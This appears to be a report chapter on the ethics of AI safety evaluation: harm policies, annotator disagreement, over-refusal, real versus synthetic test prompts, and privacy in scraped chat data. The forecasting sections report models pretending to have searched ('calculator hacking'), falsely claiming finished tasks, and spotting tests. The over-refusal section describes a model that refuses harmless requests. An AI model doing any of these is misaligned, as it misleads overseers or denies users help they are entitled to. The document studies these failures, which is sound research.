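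Written categories are also easier to extend. Annotators for Aegis 2.0 could choose "Other" and describe a harm that the policy had left out. Ghosh and colleagues later sorted these descriptions into nine more categories, including fraud, malware and manipulation. They report that a model trained with the longer list was better at telling safe from unsafe text, even though the safe and unsafe labels were the same.

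The other main benefit of a written policy is consistency. *AILuminate* requires annotators to apply the policy whatever their personal beliefs, and to flag a case for further review if they can't decide. Without such a rule, whether a prompt counts as harmful could depend on which annotator saw it. But a written policy can still leave room for personal reactions. The instructions for Aegis 2.0 suggest that annotators consider whether a text makes them feel uncomfortable.

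### What they can't settle

A policy can be clear, public and consistently applied, and still be unjust. The near-unanimous labels from the Tencent experts show that people can apply a policy consistently, but not that the policy counts the right prompts as harmful.

Companies write policies for their own purposes, such as satisfying customers, obeying the law and avoiding embarrassment. Ghosh and colleagues say they kept some categories separate to serve different customers. A company can reasonably decide that its own chatbot won't swear, but problems arise when other people reuse its labels as a general measure of harm. Aegis 2.0 has categories for profanity and for "immoral/unethical" content, much of which is lawful in many countries. If one chatbot avoids such material, a user can switch to another, but if many developers train on the same labels, there may be no alternative. *AILuminate*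 is more careful, and describes its categories as a way to classify hazardous content, not to assess the risk of actual harm.

A company's rules can also hinder the people who might question those rules. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that OpenAI had cut off his laboratory's access to its models for breaking the usage terms. The laboratory had been generating and assessing harmful content for a red-teaming study.

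Defenders of written policies can reply that a policy may explicitly protect lawful speech. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) includes a platform policy that bans the sale of controlled substances but allows journalism, education and personal accounts of recovery if they are appropriately labelled. Under that policy, someone can write about giving up cannabis but can't offer it for sale. This is a good way to write a rule, but it works only if the person or model applying it can distinguish discussing drugs from selling them.

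Even a neutral rule can be applied unequally. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite a study by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models associated speakers of African-American English with more negative stereotypes and less prestigious jobs than speakers of Standard American English, and judged them more harshly in criminal cases. The study didn't measure how often safety classifiers flag each dialect, but a judge model with this bias could label a harmless joke between friends as a threat. Rewriting the definition of a threat wouldn't fix that. Builders could check for this bias by writing the same message in several dialects and comparing the labels.

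### The cost of refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal can harm people. Someone who asks how to recognise an abusive relationship, or whether cannabis is dangerous with a prescribed medicine, may need the answer urgently. A refusal withholds that information and implies that the person had bad intentions. Over-refusal also affects nurses, survivors of violence and people recovering from addiction more than most, because they have more reason to raise subjects that look alarming.

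López-Ávila and colleagues trained one model only on refusals. It had the lowest rate of harmful answers in their experiments, but it also refused far too many harmless requests. They describe it as a "blunt refusal machine", not a safer model. They think a policy should separate harmful requests from acceptable ones within a topic instead of ruling out the whole topic. A civics tutor, for example, might have to refuse to write propaganda about an election but still answer factual questions about it.

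To teach a model where that line is, they generated pairs of prompts on the same subject, one harmful and one harmless. They tested models on 1,539 pairs from a separate source. Adding the paired data to training cut wrongful refusals from 32.9% to 4.2%, but also cut correct refusals from 91.9% to 87.7%. The model answered about 443 more harmless prompts and about 64 more harmful ones.

Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the harm. Many people would accept it for political persuasion, where one more piece of propaganda adds little to what already exists, but hardly anyone would for nerve agents. The mix of prompts in real use matters too, because the test contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, while most users of an ordinary product ask harmless questions. Developers can measure both error rates, but someone has to decide how many wrongful refusals to accept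 to prevent one harm, and using the same number for every category of harm would be hard to defend.

### When annotators disagree

Aegis 2.0 had 12 annotators, with at least three labelling each item, and they agreed about 74% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues don't break this figure down by the annotators' backgrounds, so readers can't tell whether the disagreements came from carelessness, ambiguous text or different life experiences. Project leads reviewed samples, sent corrections and held regular training sessions about common discrepancies. This makes labels more consistent, but it also teaches annotators to judge items as the leads do.

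An annotator's background can affect what they consider harmful. One researcher hesitated over cannabis, but a colleague who had grown up under different laws might not have. Yet dataset builders rarely consider background when choosing annotators. In the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, eight of the 22 practitioners used some form of human evaluation, and most of those eight described no criteria for choosing evaluators. Some relied on students or collaborators, and one described his evaluators as well educated, with graduate degrees and good English.

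In a hypothetical project, only three of the 12 annotators recognise a coded insult in a message, because it is aimed at people like them. Those three would label the message harmful, and the other nine would label it harmless. The project sends each message to three randomly chosen annotators and keeps the majority label, so it would probably mislabel this message as harmless.

| Annotators who recognise the insult | Chance | Majority label | Votes for "harmful" |
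|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 38% | Harmless | 0 |
| One of the three | 49% | Harmless | 1 |
| Two or three of the three | 13% | Harmful | 2 or 3 |

The message ends up labelled harmless 87% of the time, although everyone who understood it considered it harmful. One remedy is to publish all the votes instead of only the majority label. That would help in the second row, where a developer could treat the single "harmful" vote as a reason to look more closely, but not in the first row, where all three annotators agreed. Publishing disagreement is useful only if the project asked the people who would have disagreed, which here means finding out which annotators know the slang and sending them the relevant messages. Dissenting votes also don't all deserve equal weight, since some annotators misread the text.

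### Grey areas and adjustable policies

Some schemes add a label between safe and unsafe. Aegis 2.0 has "Needs Caution", and *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses "Controversial" for prompts on which reasonable policies differ. Developers can then treat the middle group as unsafe under a strict setting or as safe under a loose one. A middle label suits the cannabis question better than a choice between only safe and unsafe.

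But a middle label can hide the reason for the doubt. Annotators for Aegis 2.0 used "Needs Caution" when they lacked context or were unsure, while Ghosh and colleagues also intended it for material such as dark humour, which a gaming company might tolerate and a business service might not. More context could resolve the first kind of doubt, but the second is a disagreement about values. A strict or loose setting also applies to every borderline subject at once, so a company that wants to be relaxed about cannabis and strict about self-harm needs separate settings for each category. Someone still has to decide what counts as controversial within each one.

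A more flexible approach is to let the company deploying the system write the policy. A traditional safety classifier learns a policy indirectly, from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes the policy as input along with the text to be classified, then gives a decision with its reasoning. A company in a place where cannabis is legal could permit the question about growing it by editing a sentence in the policy.

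This works only if the model follows the text it receives. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows that Llama Guard models also take a list of categories as part of their input, but they have already learned a particular set in training. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard kept to its own fixed categories even when given a custom policy. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is slow and expensive to run on everything. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, the company uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant material before its internal version of the tool applies the detailed policy. Even a well-written policy therefore has no effect on anything the small classifiers miss.

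Many companies will also struggle to write a good policy. OpenAI says in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) that even experienced teams find it hard to turn broad safety goals into precise rules. It therefore published ready-made policies on six subjects, including age-restricted goods, and encouraged developers to adapt them. Some will, but others will probably use them unchanged, just as researchers reuse the categories in AdvBench, and OpenAI would then be setting the rules for products it doesn't run.

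An adjustable policy gives more power to the deployer, but not necessarily to the people the policy affects. The outside contributors OpenAI names for its teen policies are two organisations concerned with young people's use of technology, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, rather than teenagers themselves. A working group that was open to anyone developed *AILuminate* by consensus, but most of its members were researchers and engineers, and people without the time or technical confidence to join had little say.

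Public red teaming gives people little say in what counts as harmful if it starts after a system is built. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They found that members of the public could test systems that companies had already built, but had no direct part in shaping systems still in development. Affected groups would have more influence if builders consulted them while drafting the categories, and published which suggestions they rejected and why. These groups won't always agree, so the builders would still have to choose. But if a classifier takes its policy as written text, builders can change a rule within days in response to an objection they accept, without relabeling thousands of examples.

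## Do test prompts show how a model behaves with real people?

A company that tests a model on people's conversations is using what those people typed for their own reasons, sometimes about their health, marriage or debts. The usual defence is that no other test shows as well how the model will behave after release. If synthetic prompts gave the same information, using anyone's conversations would be much harder to justify, so the realism of test prompts matters ethically as well as technically.

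Whether test prompts need to resemble real use depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester needs prompts typical of ordinary use to estimate how often a model will give dangerous answers in an ordinary week. But a prompt that no user has ever typed can show whether anyone could talk the model into helping with a nerve agent.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The most direct evidence on ordinary use comes from an OpenAI paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026). It presents a way to forecast a new model's behaviour from users' conversations with an older one.

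The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each conversation off after that message, and have the new model write the next reply in place of the old model's. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. A judge model then counts how many replies fall into each known category of misbehaviour, and the resulting rates are the forecast. After the new model's release, the same judge counts misbehaviour in the new model's replies to real users, and the researchers compare those rates with the forecast.

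They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software removed identifying details. All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results apply to only part of ChatGPT's traffic. Of the 20 categories, 11 covered content such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the rest covered dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as inventing the result of a search.

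The researchers compared OpenAI's new method, Deployment Simulation, with its existing test, Challenging Prompts, to see which better predicted whether a type of harmful content would become more or less common. Over three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

Several details make the gap less impressive. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where it predicted no change because no model had failed any of the extremism prompts. Without extremism, Deployment Simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, Deployment Simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times. Nine of the 13 large changes came from earlier models, which the researchers simulated only after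 release.

A bigger problem for the ethical argument is that Challenging Prompts also consists of real users' messages, which OpenAI selected because they had made an earlier model misbehave. The study therefore compared a random sample of real prompts with a selected one. Williams and colleagues reasonably treat the selected sample as a strong representative of conventional tests, but they did not directly test how well synthetic prompts predict these rates. The 12-to-7 result is evidence against forecasting from hand-picked hard cases, but it gives little evidence on whether a good set of synthetic prompts could replace users' conversations.

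### Where the forecasts failed

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

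The forecasts for GPT-5.4 also failed to beat the simplest possible guess, that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Deployment Simulation came closer than this guess in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer can't know in advance which categories those will be. A developer that assumed no change wouldn't need to replay anyone's conversations, but it would still need real conversations to measure the old model's rates.

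The researchers registered their forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out. They revised them after its release, having improved the simulation but not yet looked at the real rates. After looking, they corrected two errors that had both favoured their method. Deployment Simulation still did better than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories, but the researchers warn against treating this as confirmation. They published all three versions, which makes the remaining results easier to trust.

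Many of the largest errors had little to do with the prompts. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, some rates were still wrong because the simulation did not match the live product. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the match had been perfect. Real prompts therefore don't guarantee a realistic test. The method also regenerates only one reply, so it can't show how a person would have responded to it. Early experiments with longer simulations did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

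### Can a model recognise a test?

Another argument for real prompts is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of the examples in each group of conventional tests.

Those conventional tests were exam questions, coding tasks and staged scenarios that gave a model an opportunity to deceive or cheat. Many had obvious signs that they were tests, such as an exam-style format. None consisted of ordinary harmful requests, so the result doesn't show that a model could tell that a well-written message, supposedly from someone planning a fraud, was synthetic.

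A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned a test of its behaviour in 26.8% of the deception scenarios and 0.018% of real conversations, but never in the coding and exam tests. The risk of distorted results therefore seems greatest for elaborate staged scenarios. These are also the hardest tests to replace with real conversations, because few users create such situations.

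### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their transcripts. If WildChat worked as well as private data, companies would have less reason to use private conversations to test models, and outsiders could check the companies' claims.

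In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies for a random sample of about 100,000 WildChat conversations. They measured misbehaviour in 19 categories and compared the rates with those from private conversations. The correlation was 0.65, where 1 is perfect. The errors were often large, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. A prediction of 10 cases per 100,000 could therefore correspond to a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110.

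Williams and colleagues compared WildChat with recent private conversations for three of the models. The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with the private conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

The difference between 1.75 and 2.44 roughly measures how much accuracy OpenAI gains by replaying private conversations. For ordinary chat, that is a modest gain to weigh against the privacy of a million conversations. But OpenAI had to check WildChat against private data to find out how well it works, and someone will have to repeat the check as people's habits change. Checking occasionally takes fewer private conversations than replaying them for every release.

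The case for WildChat is much weaker for agents (models that use tools to carry out longer tasks). Sheahan and Carroll identified six categories closely connected to such work, including false claims to have finished a task. Errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. WildChat's conversations are old and mostly short. About two-thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

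People who contribute to a public dataset may also differ from other users. *ShareChat* (2025), which presents another collection of chatbot conversations, reports that an OpenAI classifier flagged 2.9% of its user messages as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat and 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Estimates of how often users send toxic messages could therefore double depending on the collection used.

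Real text from the wrong setting can be misleading too. *Opir* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that toxicity classifiers trained on social media posts were much less accurate on conversations with chatbots. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) reviewed health benchmarks and found that only 73 queries (0.39%) mentioned suicidal thoughts, with 62 coming from forum posts and 9 from conversational tests. Even sincere forum posts can't show whether a chatbot would calm or worsen a crisis over several exchanges.

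### A synthetic test that gave almost the same ranking

One result from Sheahan and Carroll supports using synthetic prompts. They gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned behaviour in the replies. They compared the resulting ranking of models with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates whole conversations designed to provoke deception, resistance to oversight and other serious misconduct. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

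Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement and say they don't know which is correct. WildChat may measure a general tendency to behave safely that also affects what a model does when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary failures, such as inventing facts or complying too readily. In that case, the agreement would show only that both methods measure a model's general quality and safety, and would reveal little about rare, serious misconduct.

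The second explanation assumes less, because common failures can easily dominate an average. Both sets of scores also follow a similar trend over time, so newer models may do better on any sensible test. A smaller problem is that the researchers had to infer some model names in the Petri results from release dates. Another is that the judge was an OpenAI model, which may favour OpenAI's models. Using a different judge barely changed the ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

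Still, someone who only wants to rank models by their behavior may not need users' conversations. But a ranking does not measure how often any model fails, and even the best of the 11 could be giving dangerous answers every day.

### Same meaning, different wording

Matching real and synthetic text in pairs allows a more controlled comparison. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a model without safety training rewrite 200 harmful posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board. An OpenAI classifier still rated 184 of the rewrites as harmful. The researchers asked nine models to perform nine harmless tasks, such as translation, on both versions of these 184 posts, and counted how many tasks produced a harmful reply.

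The two versions gave almost identical results. GPT-5.2, for example, produced harmful replies in an average of 3.27 tasks with the real posts and 3.20 with the rewrites. The averages differed by less than 0.1 for all nine models, and the researchers found no significant differences.

This is good evidence that a model can reword text without changing the result. But the rewrites deliberately kept the meaning of the originals, so the test could not show whether a model would have produced the same content without them. The posts were also material for a model to process, whereas most harmful prompts are requests. Chu and colleagues warn that real requests may differ from theirs in tone, length and intent, and that their rates should be read with caution.

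Other researchers have trained systems on synthetic text and tested them on text written by people. Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic vs. Gold*, did this with cyberbullying classifiers. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, trained models to rewrite toxic sentences politely. They generated the toxic examples from the neutral half of an existing dataset and a set of negative reviews.

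| Study | Measure | Trained on human text | Trained on synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic vs. Gold* | Accuracy in detecting cyberbullying | 81.5% | 75.8% |
| Pletenev and colleagues, neutral sentences | Combined score for polite rewriting | 0.481 | 0.428–0.459 |
| Pletenev and colleagues, negative reviews | The same | 0.481 | 0.322–0.362 |

Models trained on human text scored higher every time, but the test by Pletenev and colleagues favored them because their training examples came from the same dataset as the test. The researchers attribute the synthetic data's poor results to a narrow vocabulary of insults. One model used a single swear word more than 15,000 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared about 6,000 times. But vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because one set generated from reviews contained 386 different insults, almost as many as the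 390 in the human data, and the model trained on it still scored only 0.338. The researchers also found that adding insults to a negative review often distorted its meaning.

In the cyberbullying study, a classifier trained on human text labelled by a model reached 79.1%. More than half of the gap between 75.8% and 81.5% therefore seems to come from the synthetic text, and the rest from the labels.

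*PersonaHate* (2026) provides more favourable evidence. It reports that hate speech written by a model in the voices of invented speakers was effective for training detectors, which the researchers tested on four outside benchmarks. But they based the invented speakers on real hateful posts, so this method also depends on other people's words.

Synthetic text can look convincing overall but get important details wrong. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compared generated bullying conversations with ones written by teenagers acting out assigned roles. The models reproduced the general pattern of bullies, victims and supporters, but GPT-4o toned down the abuse and Grok-2 exaggerated it. Switching generators could therefore make a safety test easier or harder. Role-play by teenagers avoids using a real victim's messages, but it may also differ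 from real bullying.

Generated text also tends to vary less. *Improving Suicidal Ideation Detection in Social Media Posts* found that synthetic posts had about the same average diversity of content as real ones but varied much less around that average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.17 and 0.75 in two real datasets. Simulating users with models doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) found that simulated users reproduced the patterns of the dataset they had learned from so reliably that a classifier could often identify it. Real conversations can also be harder to interpret. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people more often rejected or doubted the traits a model had inferred about users when it worked from real conversations.

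A builder who tests only on synthetic text may never notice these problems. In *Synthetic vs. Gold*, classifiers often scored above 90% on synthetic validation data, well above their accuracy on human text. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) gives an extreme example with images. The researchers trained a classifier to give correct answers on synthetic pictures and wrong answers on real ones, so a test using only synthetic pictures would have missed the fault. This is a reason to keep some human text for testing, which may need far less of it than training does.

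### What a perfect score can prove

Suppose a model answers a few hundred test prompts without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

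| Prompts with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible per million similar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

The bound applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. If a generator wrote the 3,000 prompts, the bound covers only other prompts from that generator. Users may ask for things the generator never produces, and the model's failure rate on those requests could be higher or lower than 0.1%.

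The prompts must also be independent. If 3,000 prompts are 60 rewordings of each of 50 ideas, and the model treats all rewordings of an idea alike, the tester has only 50 independent results, and the bound is 6%. The bound also doubles if the judge catches only half of the failures.

OpenAI's extremism results show that a perfect test score may mean little. GPT-5.4 failed none of the Challenging Prompts on extremism, but after its release it produced extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 replies. A tester would need about 65,000 randomly chosen prompts with no failures to show that a rate was below that level. Few hand-built tests are that large, and even a larger test wouldn't help if its prompts were unlike those that users send.

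### Testing for rare and severe harm

Random samples of real conversations are a poor way to find very rare failures. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A sample of a million would have about a 10% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would require about 30 million. Collecting 30 million private conversations to look for one such failure would be hard to defend when a tester could write the relevant prompts directly.

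Synthetic prompts are most useful for testing requests that don't appear in real conversations. A tester can generate hundreds of requests about a dangerous pathogen even if no user has ever asked about one. They can also test a new tool before anyone has used it, when past conversations can't include requests that depend on it. And they don't have to search for messages from people in crisis, which are among the most private that a company holds.

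Stress tests don't need typical prompts, because a single failure proves that the model can fail in that way. A developer who finds that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent should fix it before knowing how many users would ask. But even if half of the answers in a stress test are harmful, the share in ordinary use could be less than one in a thousand.

Testers can sometimes combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose a classifier finds that one conversation in 10,000 involves a suicidal user, and a model gives a dangerous answer to 2% of synthetic versions of such conversations. The estimated rate of dangerous answers is then two per million conversations, and nobody has had to read a user's messages. But if real users express themselves less clearly than the synthetic ones, and the model fails 10% of the time with them, the true rate is five times higher. Testers would need some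 real conversations to discover this, but a few hundred involving suicidal users would probably be enough.

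## May words posted in public be collected for safety research?

A tester who needs a few hundred messages from people in crisis can find them most easily on public websites. Builders of safety datasets also collect material there such as forum posts, hostile messages, shared jailbreaks, photographs, and chatbot conversations that users have published by link. They also copy datasets that someone else took from the web, sometimes years earlier. The people who wrote this material or appear in it seldom know that it has been collected.

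The usual defence is that people give up any claim to privacy when they post in public. A researcher who copies a forum post sees only what any visitor could see. Employers, advertisers and criminals can read it too, so a rule that binds only researchers protects very little. Asking permission for 100,000 posts is impractical, especially when many of the accounts are abandoned. Leaving the posts out of research can also do harm, because a chatbot that nobody has tested on real distress may fail people who are in distress. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya observe in *Privacy in Public?* that academics, governments and companies have been able to collect data with few formal ethical challenges because social media is public.

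A public post isn't secret, but people can care about more than secrecy. Passengers on a bus can overhear a conversation, yet the speakers could fairly object if a stranger recorded their journeys for a year and published the transcripts. Copying also takes away the author's power to delete, because a post removed from the forum stays in the dataset. Many posts also describe people who didn't write them, such as a man whose sister discusses his addiction online.

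*But the data is already public* (Zimmer, 2010) examines a dataset of Facebook profiles from an entire year group at an American university, which researchers released in 2008. The researchers had tried in good faith to hide the university's identity, but outsiders soon worked it out, which put the students' privacy at risk. The assistants who downloaded the profiles belonged to the university's network, so they may have seen pages that Facebook hid from everyone else. "Public" can therefore mean visible to classmates, to anyone with an account or to the whole world, and a collector who treats these as the same is deciding for other people who may see their posts. The problem recurred in 2016, when, according to Tiidenberg's *Ethics in digital research*, a student researcher released the data of 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid and claimed to have done it for the good of scholarship.

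### A forum post becomes a test prompt

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why people can object to the reuse of something they posted openly. In her view, privacy means that information moves in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it. She describes each movement by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. A doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's infection but may not tell the patient's employer, because the recipient and the terms are different.

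Suppose a woman writes under a nickname on a forum for people with depression. She says she has thought about suicide since her sister found a letter she had hidden in the piano stool, and she asks how other people get through the night. A researcher copies the post into a safety dataset to test whether chatbots respond well to people at risk.

| | On the forum | In the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| **Who sends it?** | The woman | The researcher |
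| **Who receives it?** | Other members, and anyone else who visits | Labellers, developers and whoever downloads the dataset |
| **Whom is it about?** | The woman and her sister | The same two people |
| **What kind of information is it?** | A request for support | An example from the self-harm category |
| **On what terms?** | Members may reply, and she can delete it | Nobody replies, and she can't delete the copies |

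Everything has changed except whom the post is about. Nissenbaum treats such a change as a sign that the new use may be wrong, and then asks whether it serves people's interests, and the purpose of the original setting, well enough to justify it. Better chatbots could help people like this woman. But the forum exists so that members can write openly, and they may write less openly or leave if they discover that outsiders are collecting their posts. The researcher could instead ask members to contribute messages, or write new ones based on what clinicians know. Copying her post word for word is hard to justify, because the test would work with another message of the same kind.

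Such reuse already happens. Forum posts supplied most of the queries about suicidal thoughts in the review of health benchmarks.

Nissenbaum's theory works best where people agree about what is normal. Members of the same forum may expect different things, and people may not yet have settled expectations about a new technology. Some expectations also shouldn't be respected, such as when a group that organises harassment expects outsiders never to report what they read. The second step deals with this problem, but it relies on researchers to weigh the benefits of their own projects.

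The Association of Internet Researchers, an international scholarly society, reaches similar conclusions in its ethics guidelines, first issued in 2002 and revised in 2012 and 2019. It asks researchers to judge each project on its facts and to reconsider at every stage, from collection to publication, rather than treat all public posts as free to use or off limits. It accepts that people may speak in a public place and still expect some privacy, and that the more vulnerable they are, the more a researcher must do to protect them. Where a study is too large to ask everyone, it suggests in the 2019 version that researchers seek consent at least from the people they want to quote. That is workable for an article that quotes five posts, but a published dataset of whole posts quotes everyone in it, so following the suggestion would mean asking all of them.

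### ShareGPT

ShareGPT was a browser extension that turned a ChatGPT conversation into a web page with its own link. Its users got mixed messages about who would read those pages. At launch, TechCrunch's *ShareGPT lets you easily share your ChatGPT conversations* presented it as a way to share them "with the world". In the store listing, *ShareGPT*, Eccleston, one of its two developers, mentions sharing links "with your friends" and declares that users' data is not used or transferred for purposes unrelated to the extension's core function. This version of the listing dates from June 2023, so earlier users may have seen different wording.

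By then, researchers had collected the conversations. The Vicuna Team (2023) took about 70,000 of them to train a chatbot, and AIhub's *Koala* (2023) describes another chatbot whose developers took around 60,000. Both groups used public APIs, which let one program request data from another. The Vicuna Team said it had no plan to release the dataset, which limited how far the conversations would spread from its copy.

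Less care went into *ShareGPT52K90K*, a public copy of about 90,000 conversations. Its description says that an anonymous 4chan user "allegedly" scraped them. Whoever wrote the description reasoned that the dataset should contain little or no personal information because ChatGPT warns users not to enter any. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran a detection tool on ShareGPT conversations and found personal details in most users' queries. The true share is probably lower, because the tool sometimes mistook computer code for personal details and some of the names may have been fictional. But when the researchers checked rarer details by hand, such as email and postal addresses, many belonged to real people.

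Mireshghallah and colleagues say that users had opted to share the conversations, but also that the data was collected without their consent. Both can be true, because someone who posted a ShareGPT link on Twitter could expect strangers to read it but had little reason to expect that it would train another chatbot or end up in a file of uncertain origin. Researchers are still using the conversations more than three years later, for example in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (October 2026).

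### Shared links and search engines

OpenAI later gave ChatGPT its own share button. CPO Magazine compares the resulting link to a Google Docs link, which people send to particular colleagues. Under the button was a small checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable", and Growtika's *ChatGPT Chats Were Indexed Then Removed From Search but Still Remain Online* (2025) argues that people ticked it without thinking it through. In the summer of 2025, journalists found long lists of conversations by searching Google for part of the web address the links shared. Morris (2025) reported in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* that OpenAI removed the feature after complaints and called it a "short-lived experiment".

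By then it was too late to withdraw all the conversations. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reported that a researcher had already scraped almost 100,000, including discussions of confidential contracts and relationship problems. Its later article, *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable*, reported that a researcher had found more than 130,000 shared conversations on the Internet Archive, a public library of old web pages.

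*ShareChat* used the same archive to find links. The dataset came out in December 2025, four months after OpenAI withdrew its feature, and 102,740 of the 142,808 conversations came from ChatGPT. An ethics review board approved the work, and the researchers used software to remove names, phone numbers and other identifying details. The paper defends the collection on the grounds that users "voluntarily generated and shared" the links, and that the researchers did not bypass any login or take private data.

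They also argue that people who agree in advance to have their conversations collected may behave differently because they know researchers are watching, a problem ShareChat avoids. The point is reasonable as a matter of method, but it weakens this case. If people wrote naturally because they didn't expect researchers to read their conversations, pressing a share button can't count as agreeing to take part in research.

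People who ticked the "discoverable" box have a weaker complaint than those who only made a link for a friend, but the archive's copies don't show who ticked it. Even those who did accepted only that their conversation could be found through a search, which is different from agreeing to have it stored in a file and labelled as harmful.

The *sharetrawl* dataset extends ShareChat and had 244,484 conversations in September 2026. Its maintainers built it for safety research because other public datasets often remove harmful content. They had models score nearly all the conversations for harm and flagged 14,998, including 783 for self-harm. They approve each request for access by hand and forbid users to try to identify anyone. If someone asks them to remove a conversation, they also delete it from earlier versions of the dataset.

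These are real protections, but each row can include the conversation's original link and the post or forum thread where the maintainers found it. A reader may be able to trace a conversation about self-harm to the account of the person who shared it. Removal also depends on people learning that the dataset exists. They then have to request removal by opening a discussion on the dataset's community page and giving the link, which draws attention to the conversation they want to hide.

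The confusion about sharing has continued. *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) reports that shared Claude conversations appeared in Google results in July 2026, some reportedly with names, addresses and keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic replied that people who share a conversation make it publicly accessible, and that other services may archive it. This is technically accurate, but Nolan notes that people usually use the share button to send a conversation to one person or a small group. A collector who knows this can't assume that every shared link was meant for the public.

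### Photographs

The person who posts a photograph is often not the person in it. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for training classifiers to judge images and conversations about them. They began with 211.4 million images from the web. They took 146.1 million of these directly from news outlets, social media, streaming services and literary sources, and the rest from search engines and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They also generated 26.8 million images with models.

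A program compared each image with more than 8,000 descriptions of risky scenes and kept the close matches. Models then wrote requests about each image and answers to them, some deliberately harmful. After further selection, the dataset had 746,895 different images, an unstated share of them real photographs. Someone who posted a picture of a street fight could expect friends and strangers to look at it, but would probably not have expected a model to write harmful requests about it.

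Wang and colleagues excluded images that their checks flagged as showing minors, identifiable faces, visible watermarks or clear privacy or ownership problems. This meets much of the objection, because a picture of an unrecognisable crowd reveals little about anyone in it. They admit that automated filters can't catch everything at this scale, and ask users to report what the filters missed. But the people best placed to report a photograph are those in it, and they are unlikely to look through a dataset for training classifiers. The researchers had people check 4,500 items and found 94.3% correct, but they don't report how many identifiable faces the filters missed. If one image in a thousand still showed a recognisable person, the dataset would contain about 750 such images.

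### People who post abuse

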